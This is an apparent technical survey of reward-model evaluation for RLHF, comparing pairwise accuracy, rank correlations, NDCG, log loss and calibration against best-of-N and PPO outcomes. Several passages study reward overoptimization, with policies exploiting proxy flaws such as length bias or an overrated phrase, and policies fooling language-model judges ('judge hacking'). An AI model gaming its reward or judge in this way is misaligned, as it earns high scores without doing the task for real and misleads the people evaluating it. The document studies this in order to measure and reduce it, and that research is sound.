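Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the true reward and $\sigma$ that of the noise. The correlation between true and learned reward is then

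$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

For two random answers, the difference in true reward and the difference in learned reward are also normal with correlation ρ. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. After rescaling, one can picture each pair of answers as a point in the plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ, so the chance of an error is arccos(ρ)/π. Hence

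$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The second step uses a result from Gao and colleagues. If an answer's learned reward is $c$ points above average, its expected true reward is only $\rho^2 c$ points above average, because part of a high score is luck.

| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Real share of apparent gain, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
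| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 98% |

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to noise as large as the true variation in quality. This example uses best-of-16 with both standard deviations equal to 1. The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77 above the mean. The learned reward has a larger standard deviation, 1.41, so the chosen answer appears to be 2.50 points better than average. Half of that gain, 1.25 points, is real. Choosing by the true reward would have gained 1.77 points, so the reward model achieves 71% of the possible gain. It can therefore be quite useful even though it overstates the gain by a factor of two. The 71% is the normalised drop ratio, which always equals ρ under these assumptions.

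### Why real reward models depart from the formula

Gao and colleagues point out that, under this formula, true reward would always rise as optimization raised the proxy's score, only more slowly. The decline in true reward that they observed must therefore have another cause.

Wen and colleagues found reward models that lay well off the predicted curve. Ground-truth reward hardly fell, however large they made N in best-of-N sampling, when the ground truth was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. It fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the ground truth was a model trained with 15% of the labels flipped, including some proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

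Random noise produces regressional Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest players are good but not the best. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the decline. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw.

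The formula can also fail because the errors are not normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimization can reduce the true reward if very large errors are common enough. Accuracy may barely reflect such errors. In an invented example, a reward model scores every answer perfectly, except that it overrates answers containing a certain phrase by 20 points. One answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, and all such answers are of average quality. Few test pairs include the phrase, so accuracy is about 99.9%. In best-of-16, the phrase appears in 1.6% of draws, and the average gain is 1.74 standard deviations of quality. In best-of-1,280, it appears in 72% of draws, an answer containing it is selected each time, and the average gain drops to 0.92.

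A reward model's accuracy can fall as the policy trains, and measuring it beforehand cannot show how fast it will fall. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this decline in a toy problem where each "answer" is a point in a square. The reward model was accurate on points the initial policy chose but became much less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward improved at first, then worsened. Retraining the reward model with more weight on points near the current policy let training reach a nearly optimal policy.

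### When the less accurate reward model did better

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on human labels with those trained on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They measured the reward models' accuracy against held-out human preferences and had people judge the policies trained with them.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Human judgement of the policies |
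|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Each preferred 50% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | AI-label policy preferred 52% of the time (not significant) |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | Harmless answers: 76% with human labels, 88% with AI labels |

The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on all three tasks, but none produced a clearly better policy, and the one for harmlessness produced a clearly worse policy. Lee and colleagues note that the accuracy comparison favors human labels because the held-out test pairs come from the same source as the human training labels.

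A second comparison avoids that problem, since both reward models learned from AI labels for summaries. PaLM 2 produced one set of labels from a short instruction and the other from a detailed instruction with a request to reason first. The reward models trained on them had accuracies of 77.9% and 74.2%, respectively. Human raters nevertheless preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The labels behind that reward model agreed slightly more often with human raters (78.0% against 76.1%), so the better labels led to the better policy even though they produced the less accurate reward model. This is a single pair of training runs, and Lee and colleagues warn against generalizing from it. They still regard accuracy as correlated with usefulness, but hold that the real test is to train a policy and have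 people evaluate it.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to answer factual questions from the QA-FEEDBACK dataset. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. By stopping the reward models' training at different points, they obtained accuracies of 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. They then trained policies with PPO and stopped a run if the policy moved too far from its starting point. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

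The evidence for a paradox is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, and their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly above that of the best reward model tested. Errors in their scores could therefore explain some of how the policies ranked. Each task also had only one most accurate reward model and many less accurate ones, so the best policy would usually come from a less accurate one even if accuracy made no difference. The paper presents the policy results as surface plots, without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset, one family of policies and one type of reward model. Their results fit the view that the most accurate reward model is not always the best choice, but they don't establish that a developer should prefer a less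 accurate one.

### Newer reward models and language-model judges

Work since 2025 mostly confirms that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the language model trained with it. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Low-scoring reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Compatibility mattered more than the score, and performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy built on a different base. A leaderboard can therefore help rule out poor reward models, but it is little help in choosing among the top ones for a particular policy.

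*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some misordered pairs are harmless or even helpful during training. The paper's modified accuracy measures, which account for this, usually predicted the outcome better, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers more support for accuracy when it is measured on the right test. It reports that scores on its pairs, which depend on individual users' preferences, track best-of-N and PPO results much more closely than scores on other benchmarks do.

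Many developers now train policies against language-model judges, which can also be overoptimized. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges based on Qwen3-1.7B and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth. All the policies eventually earned very high scores from the judges they were trained against. However, gpt-oss-120b's ratings fell to a very low level for policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Its ratings peaked higher and fell less for policies trained with judges that reasoned before answering.

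Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, offers some evidence that accuracy matters. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics problems, where one can check whether the judge accepts wrong answers, and measured each judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUC is closely related to ranking accuracy. Over 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply (Spearman correlation −0.69). But better resistance did not mean a better policy, since no combination raised the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. Even rewarding truly correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 5 points, so there was little room for any judge to improve it. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's quality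 from that of its advantage in capability over the policy.

It is less clear how the policy's size affects overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less, but that ground-truth reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against language-model judges. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline at around step 130, while the 4-billion one peaked at around step 320 and the two smallest near the end of the run. The two results may be compatible, because a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Still, a judge that remains reliable throughout a small policy's training run may fail early in a larger one's.

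## Do measures over many answers per prompt say more than pairs?

Measures that use several answers per prompt predict a policy's quality slightly better than accuracy on single pairs. Part of the improvement comes from making more comparisons, since many alternative formulas carry much the same information as accuracy. Which answers go into the test matters more than the number of comparisons or the formula.

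### Rank correlations

With several answers to one prompt, one can rank them by true quality and again by the reward model's scores, then calculate how well the two rankings agree. Kendall's τ does this by counting pairs. If $n_c$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $n_d$ have opposite orders, then for N answers

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Without ties, accuracy is $n_c$ divided by the number of pairs, so τ is twice the accuracy minus one. In the earlier example with four answers, Models X and Y each order five of the six pairs correctly, so both have a τ of 0.67.

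Spearman's ρ uses the difference $d_i$ between an answer's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

X and Y each move two answers by one place, so both have a Spearman's ρ of 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. One large displacement lowers ρ more than several small ones, so ρ can differ from accuracy. But a swap at the top lowers ρ by the same amount as a swap at the bottom.

Chatterjee's ξ, which the statistician Sourav Chatterjee proposed in 2020, works differently. List the answers from worst to best by true quality, write down the rank $R$ that the reward model gives each one, and add up the jumps between neighbors:

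$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum |R_{i+1} - R_i|}{N^2-1}$$

For X the ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and for Y they are 2, 1, 3, 4. The jumps add up to 4 in both cases, so both models get 0.20. A perfect ranking of four answers gets only 0.40, and so does a completely reversed one, because ξ measures whether one quantity depends on the other, regardless of direction. A model that swaps only the middle two answers gets 0. This makes ξ an odd choice for grading a reward model on a short list, although reversals should be rare among models that are much better than chance.

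### Measures that favor the top of the ranking

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from research on search engines, where the first few results matter most. It adds up the quality $q_i$ of the answers in the order the reward model ranks them, giving less weight to lower positions:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{q_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the ideal order. With four answers, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. X gets 16.61/16.98 = 0.978 and Y gets 16.70/16.98 = 0.984. Y scores higher because its mistake is at the bottom, but only slightly, because the answers it misorders are further apart in quality. If the gains are ranks (3 for the best answer down to 0 for the worst) instead of quality, the gap widens, with X at 0.922 and Y at 0.985.

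Y passes and X fails on best-of-N accuracy, which requires the best answer to outscore every other. Another measure is the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the selected answer achieves. The four answers average 5.75 in quality, so X achieves (8 − 5.75)/(9 − 5.75), or 69%, and Y achieves 100%.

A best-of-K curve repeats this calculation for different numbers of candidates. If K answers are drawn at random from a pool of N, the answer that the reward model ranks in position i is selected with probability

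$$\binom{N-i}{K-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

One pool of answers is therefore enough to draw the whole curve. X achieves 93% of the possible improvement at K = 2, 83% at K = 3 and 69% at K = 4, while Y achieves 70%, 100% and 100%. No single number can show that the curves cross between K = 2 and K = 3.

| Measure | Perfect order | Model X | Model Y | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over pairs | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
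| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| NDCG, quality as gain | 1 | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.709 |
| NDCG, rank as gain | 1 | 0.922 | 0.985 | 0.614 |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of best-of-4 improvement | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | −1.46 |

A poor ranking can still have a high NDCG. In this example, random orders average 0.87 and the worst possible order still gets 0.71. This makes the strong link to training outcomes that *Personalized RewardBench* reports look much weaker. Its ranking of reward models has an NDCG of 0.918 against their best-of-N results and 0.927 against their PPO results, but the Spearman correlations for the same rankings are only 0.26 and 0.37. The comparison covers just six reward models, so correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

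### Five answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues tested whether such measures predict outcomes better than pairs do. They scored five answers to each prompt with the ten reward models from their main experiment. They calculated each measure per prompt, averaged it over prompts, and correlated the averages with how well the optimized policies did. They repeated this for 64 random draws of answers, and the ± values show the spread across draws.

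| Measure | Spearman correlation with best-of-N outcome | Spearman correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Share of best-of-5 improvement | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
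| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |

ξ came out highest, but its lead over single pairs (0.042 for best-of-N and 0.046 for PPO) is about as large as the spread for single pairs. Someone who builds one test set could easily see a smaller lead, or none. Keeping the accuracy formula and using all ten pairs already gives half of the improvement for best-of-N and more than half for PPO. It also cuts the spread by more than half, which may be the more useful benefit.

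The remaining differences are hard to interpret. Kendall's τ and accuracy over all pairs should correlate equally well with the outcome, apart from the effect of ties, which Wen and colleagues describe as rare. But in the table, their correlations differ by 0.009 for best-of-N and 0.015 for PPO. Details of the calculation can evidently shift a correlation by that much, and the correlations for ξ are only 0.021 and 0.017 higher than those for accuracy over all pairs.

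The measures that favor the top of the ranking did no better than the others, even for best-of-N. This is likely because the experiment selected from 1,280 answers, and the best of five random answers is usually far from the best of 1,280.

Five answers take more work to collect and label than two, so Wen and colleagues also compared tests with the same total number of answers. More answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. They also produce more pairs, since 5,000 answers make 2,500 pairs at two per prompt but 10,000 at five. The advantage shrank as the test set grew, and it also appeared with a different language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, as the policy.

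A fixed labeling budget is a harder test for using more answers per prompt, because each extra answer takes more comparisons to rank. Wen and colleagues measured the budget in comparisons and simulated raters who sorted the answers to each prompt two at a time. The raters made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model, choosing correctly 88% of the time when two answers differed by one point of ground-truth reward. An efficient method can sort five answers, which form ten pairs, in up to seven comparisons, so the saving over comparing every pair is modest. More answers per prompt still helped best-of-N, but on a small budget the benefit faded quickly as the number of answers grew. PPO did not benefit significantly.

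### Benchmarks with longer lists

Two benchmarks apply the best-of-N rule on a larger scale. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took real user requests covering 49 scenarios, collected answers from 14 language models and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. From the grades they built about 17,000 pairs and 3,800 lists, where each list contains a winner and at least two losers.

Scores on the lists averaged 17.5 points lower than on the pairs and varied more between models. The models ranked almost identically on the two formats for helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.93, but for harmlessness the correlation was 0.65. Gemini 1.5 Pro and InternLM2-20B-Reward had nearly the same harmlessness accuracy on pairs, at 66.1% and 67.0%, but passed 29.9% and 49.9% of the lists.

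Such a difference can arise because the list rule depends on how errors are spread across lists. A model that is right on 67% of comparisons and errs independently each time would prefer the winner to all three losers only 30% of the time. If its errors cluster in the same lists, it passes more lists. InternLM2 gives each answer one score, so an underrated winner tends to lose several comparisons at once, whereas Gemini judged each comparison separately. That may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found a larger drop on harmlessness for language-model judges (22 points) than for scoring models (16 points).

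The strict rule also magnifies the effect of labeling errors, since one wrong label can fail a model that made no mistake. In a sample of RMB's pairs, people agreed with the GPT-4 labels 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well the scoring models pick the best of five answers to questions from other benchmarks. List scores generally correlated with the results better than pair scores did, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated poorly. But the leaderboard has only eight scoring models, so a Spearman correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Zhou and colleagues did not test PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable.

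*RewardBench 2*, with one correct answer among four, has had a larger test. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, facts and instruction-following. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their results on this task. The factuality section predicted those results best. The section on prompts with several valid answers predicted them less well, probably because none of the seven benchmarks tests that skill.

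The correlation of 0.87 partly reflects favorable conditions. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. The answers also came from a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones produced so many correct answers that choosing among them provided little information. The correlation is likely to be weaker for a developer choosing among good reward models for a strong policy.

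It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from the four-answer format. For the 17 reward models in their PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues list scores on both RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.97. Spearman correlations calculated from the published scores show how well each benchmark predicts the outcomes:

| Outcome | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
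|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, all 17 models | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| PPO, all 17 models | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| PPO, the 12 models suited to the policy | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The PPO correlations over all 17 reward models are near zero because five high-scoring ones had a different base model or different training prompts from the policy. Without those five, the pairs predicted PPO results as well as the lists of four did. The lists predicted best-of-16 results slightly better, but the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and difficulty.

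### Measuring overoptimization directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, propose a measure that summarizes a whole best-of-N curve. Using the best-of-N formula from Gao and colleagues, they fit one curve, $f$, to the true reward and another, $g$, to the reward model under test, both as functions of the square root of the KL divergence. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves as a share of the area under $f$:

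$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

$k$ is the furthest point measured, and a γ of 0 means the curves coincide. Suppose selecting by the true reward gives $f(x) = x(1 - 0.1x)$, selecting by the reward model gives $g(x) = x(0.8 - 0.15x)$, and $k$ is 2.4, roughly the value for best-of-1,024. The areas are 2.42 and 1.61, so γ is 0.33. Both curves are still rising at $k$, so γ can be large even if the true reward never falls. γ measures the total shortfall, and overoptimization in the usual sense is only one possible cause.

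The team tested 14 openly available reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward can be whether the final answer is correct. γ was closely related to the results of best-of-64 and PPO, with an $r^2$ above 0.7 for PPO ($r^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains). The PPO result is more informative, because γ itself comes from best-of-N selection on these problems, which makes the best-of-64 result on them weak evidence.

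Calculating γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 evaluations, too many for routine use, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needed fewer evaluations and whose scores would track γ.

### Formula, comparisons or choice of answers

Kim and colleagues compared 16 test designs that varied in their correct answers, incorrect answers and scoring rule. The strict rule requires a correct answer to beat all the incorrect ones, and the averaged rule is accuracy over all pairs. The table shows the $r^2$ between test scores and γ for eight of the designs, with γ measured on two policies.

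| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rule | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from various models | Single pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from various models | Single pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 versions of one GPT-4o answer | Strict | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, from various models | Strict | 0.92 | 0.74 |
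| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from various models | Averaged | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from various models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | Averaged | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Rewriting the correct solutions gave the largest improvement, raising $r^2$ from 0.25 to 0.82 without adding any comparisons. Solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model could therefore separate right from wrong by style alone, or fail because it gives short answers low scores. More comparisons didn't help if the answers were too similar to each other. Three restyled versions of one wrong answer gave an $r^2$ of 0.21, compared with 0.92 for three wrong answers from different models.

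With good answers in place, increasing the number of incorrect answers from one to nine under the averaged rule added only 0.03 for the first policy. Switching to the strict rule on the same answers added another 0.08, so the formula contributed more than the extra comparisons, whereas most formulas hardly mattered in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. But this test favors the strict rule, because the rule imitates best-of-N selection, from which γ is calculated. The rule also suits mathematics, where correct answers are rarely in doubt.

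The advantage may not extend to PPO. Kim and colleagues found that the designs most closely related to γ tended to predict PPO results less well than some others. One design had an $r^2$ of almost 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. They conclude that γ is useful for checking a benchmark but that benchmark builders should not optimize for it.

Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of answers matters more than the formula. Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs predicted the best-of-N outcome better than any measure they calculated on five sampled answers, though most of the five-answer measures predicted the PPO outcome better. Kim and colleagues advise test builders to make correct and incorrect answers differ only in correctness, to draw them from many models and to compare several of each. A developer who follows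 this advice can expect to gain more than one who replaces accuracy with another formula, although the strict rule is worth adding if the reward model will be used for best-of-N and the labels are reliable.

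## Can a measure register how strongly people prefer an answer?

Log loss and the Brier score both register how confident a reward model is about each pair, which ranking accuracy ignores. Best-of-N needs only the right order, but the size of the scores matters when training a policy, weighing one prompt against another or deciding when to consult a person. Most preference datasets don't record how strongly the raters felt, so developers often have little to check the size of the scores against.

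### Measures that use the size of the scores

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores gives a probability $p$ that a rater will prefer the first answer. Let $z$ be 1 if the rater did prefer it and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{log loss} = -\big[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-z)^2$$

averaged over the test pairs. Log loss is the quantity that reward-model training minimizes, here calculated on pairs held out of training. Lower is better for both measures, and both reach their lowest expected value when $p$ equals the rater share. They differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A model that gives 99% to the losing answer incurs a log loss of 4.61 and a Brier score of 0.98. At 99.99%, the log loss doubles to 9.21 while the Brier score hardly moves, so a few such mistakes can dominate an average log loss.

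Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence and compares the average prediction $\bar p_b$ in each group with the observed frequency $\bar z_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{M}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar z_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in group $b$ and $M$ the total. It rewards honest probabilities but not the ability to tell pairs apart. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the first answer in half of the pairs and 30% do in the other half. A model that predicts 60% for every pair has a calibration error of zero, as does a model that predicts 90% and 30% correctly. Log loss separates them, at 0.67 and 0.47.

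The score margin is the average difference between the chosen answer's score and the rejected answer's. Larger differences raise it without limit, so multiplying every score by ten makes a positive margin ten times larger.

The table compares three models on a pair where 60% of raters prefer answer A. It lists the calibration error each model would have over many such pairs.

| Predicted chance that A wins | Order correct? | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Calibration error | Expected margin |
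|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 99% | Yes | 1.85 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 45% | No | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.04 |

The first two models pass on accuracy and the third fails. By log loss and Brier score, the third is nearly as good as the first, and the 99% model is by far the worst. It does worse than a coin flip, which scores 0.69 on log loss and 0.25 on Brier score. Judged by margin, though, this overconfident model does best.

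These results depend on how the test set records the raters' choices. If it keeps only the majority choice, A always wins, and log loss falls to 0.51 for the 60% model and 0.01 for the 99% model, which reverses their ranking. A fair test needs several raters per pair, or labels from randomly chosen raters over many pairs. Even then, a 60% share may reflect weak preferences or two groups with strong, opposing ones, and none of these measures can distinguish the two cases.

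### Why best-of-N can ignore calibration

Multiplying every score by 11.3 raises the 60% prediction in the example to 99% and nearly triples the log loss, but best-of-N still selects the same answer. A reward model can therefore be badly calibrated and still be excellent at selecting answers.

This may be why calibration error barely correlated with outcomes in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. The Spearman correlations were 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, far below those for accuracy. Their PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and without one, rescaling the scores doesn't change which policy is best. They also tested the Pearson correlation between true and learned scores, which depends on the relative size of the gaps between scores but not on their overall scale. It did about as well as the rank correlations, so in that experiment the size of the gaps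 added little information beyond the order.

The objection is weaker against log loss, which also worsens when a model ranks answers in the wrong order. A developer can correct the overall scale by multiplying all scores by one constant, chosen on a separate set of pairs. After this correction, log loss no longer penalizes a model for the scale of its scores, only for a wrong order or wrong relative gaps.

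### Where the size of the scores matters

In RLHF with a penalty for departing from the starting model, the size of the scores determines how far the policy moves. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give the standard formula for the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model finds two answers equally likely, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores one answer 0.2 points higher. Training then makes the higher-scoring answer 7.4 times as likely as the other. If the reward model doubled all its scores, that answer would become 55 times as likely. The developer could offset this by doubling β.

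Errors in the relative gaps between scores are harder to offset. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method now common for reasoning models, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If four answers score 9, 8, 5 and 1, the results are 1.04, 0.72, −0.24 and −1.53. Another reward model might give the same answers 9, 3, 2 and 1, which results in 1.69, −0.24, −0.56 and −0.88. Both models rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy and pick the same answer in best-of-4, but training makes the second-best answer more likely under the first model and less likely under the other.

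GRPO also discards differences between prompts in how strongly one answer is preferred. With two answers per prompt, the normalized scores are practically always 1 and −1, whether the original scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. Collecting better data on preference strength therefore helps a developer less if their training method discards that information.

Strength of preference also matters when one model is better on some prompts and worse on others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example where one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is far more valuable overall.

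Accuracy can register how strongly people prefer an answer if each pair is weighted by the strength of its preference. In the earlier example of four answers with qualities 9, 8, 5 and 1, the gaps in the six pairs add up to 27. Model X misorders a pair with a gap of 1 and scores 26/27, or 96%. Model Y misorders a pair with a gap of 4 and scores 23/27, or 85%. Weighting by strength favors X, although Y makes the better choice in best-of-4.

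Calibration matters most directly when a system must decide whether to consult a person, because rescaling the scores can change that decision. Suppose a wrong choice loses 10 points and asking loses 1, so the system should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%. On the pair with a 60% share, the overconfident model estimates that chance at 1% and doesn't ask, for an expected loss of 4 points, while the calibrated model estimates it at 40% and asks, for a loss of 1.

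### Do accuracy and log loss disagree in practice?

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. Frankel and colleagues calculated both accuracy and log loss in a simulation of their method, which trains on a few human labels and many machine-made ones. The true reward was a weighted sum of 20 features, and each method learned from up to 50 human-labeled pairs and 5,000 machine-labeled ones. They report accuracy on 10,000 test pairs and state that log loss showed consistent trends, but give no figures for it. Agreement between the two measures is unsurprising here because every method fitted the same simple and correct kind of model.

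Their accuracy results suggest that weighting test pairs by strength of preference would shrink their method's lead. When they split the pairs by the gap in true reward, the lead came mainly from pairs with small gaps, which would count for less. On pairs with large gaps, all the methods that used machine-made labels did about equally well.

Chen and colleagues found that loss and accuracy diverged during DPO training, but they measured the policy's ranking accuracy, so their result is weaker evidence of how the two measures would rank separate reward models.

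### Asking raters for a grade

The simplest way to find out how strongly people prefer an answer is to ask them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair of answers. Raters could call either answer slightly better, better or much better. The team coded these ratings as 1, 2 or 3, with a minus sign if the rater preferred the first answer.

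Raters often gave different grades. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw grades scored 0.489. The team then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and removed pairs where those three still differed by more than two points, which raised κ to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average grade near zero raised it to 0.878. Much of the increase is automatic, because the team removed disagreement before measuring agreement again. The raw figure is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a single person's grade.

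Before comparing the answers, the same raters had scored each one separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference, though collecting both from the same people in the same task probably raised that figure. Separate ratings miss small differences, since raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had equal helpfulness scores.

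With separate ratings, each score has a fixed meaning. A model trained to predict these ratings gives about 4 to a perfectly helpful answer and 0 to an unhelpful one, so a developer can discard all training examples that score below a threshold. The team's best Bradley-Terry model scored the RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, a range that provides no such threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using the grade $m$ in training. Writing Δ for the chosen answer's lead, the losses are

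$$\text{margin loss} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled loss} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

For a pair with a lead of 2 and a grade of 3 ("much better"), the ordinary loss is 0.13, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.38. The margin loss requires a larger lead for a stronger preference. The scaled loss counts the pair three times without requiring a particular lead.

Scaled loss gave 92.7% accuracy on RewardBench, against 91.5% for both the ordinary and the margin loss. Training on the strength of preferences thus seems to have helped the model learn which answer people prefer, which is all that RewardBench tests. A model trained only on the separate helpfulness ratings did about as well, at 93.0%, so how raters expressed strength made little difference.

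The benefit did not clearly carry over to policies trained with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena-Hard, which measures win rates with a language model as the judge, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about 3 points.

### The case for cardinal feedback

Ordinal feedback records which answer is better, and cardinal feedback records how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the best policy from ordinal feedback alone. Their proof uses two policies, one that does better on a first prompt and one that does better on a second. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their preference labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same policy, even though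 a different policy is best for each.

The proof shows that ordinal labels can fail, but not how often they do. If one policy is better on every prompt, ordinal labels are sufficient. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they had at the start. The proof also assumes that raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Asking a rater whether correcting the medical error matters more than making both small improvements would also produce an ordinal answer, but that answer would settle which model is better in that example.

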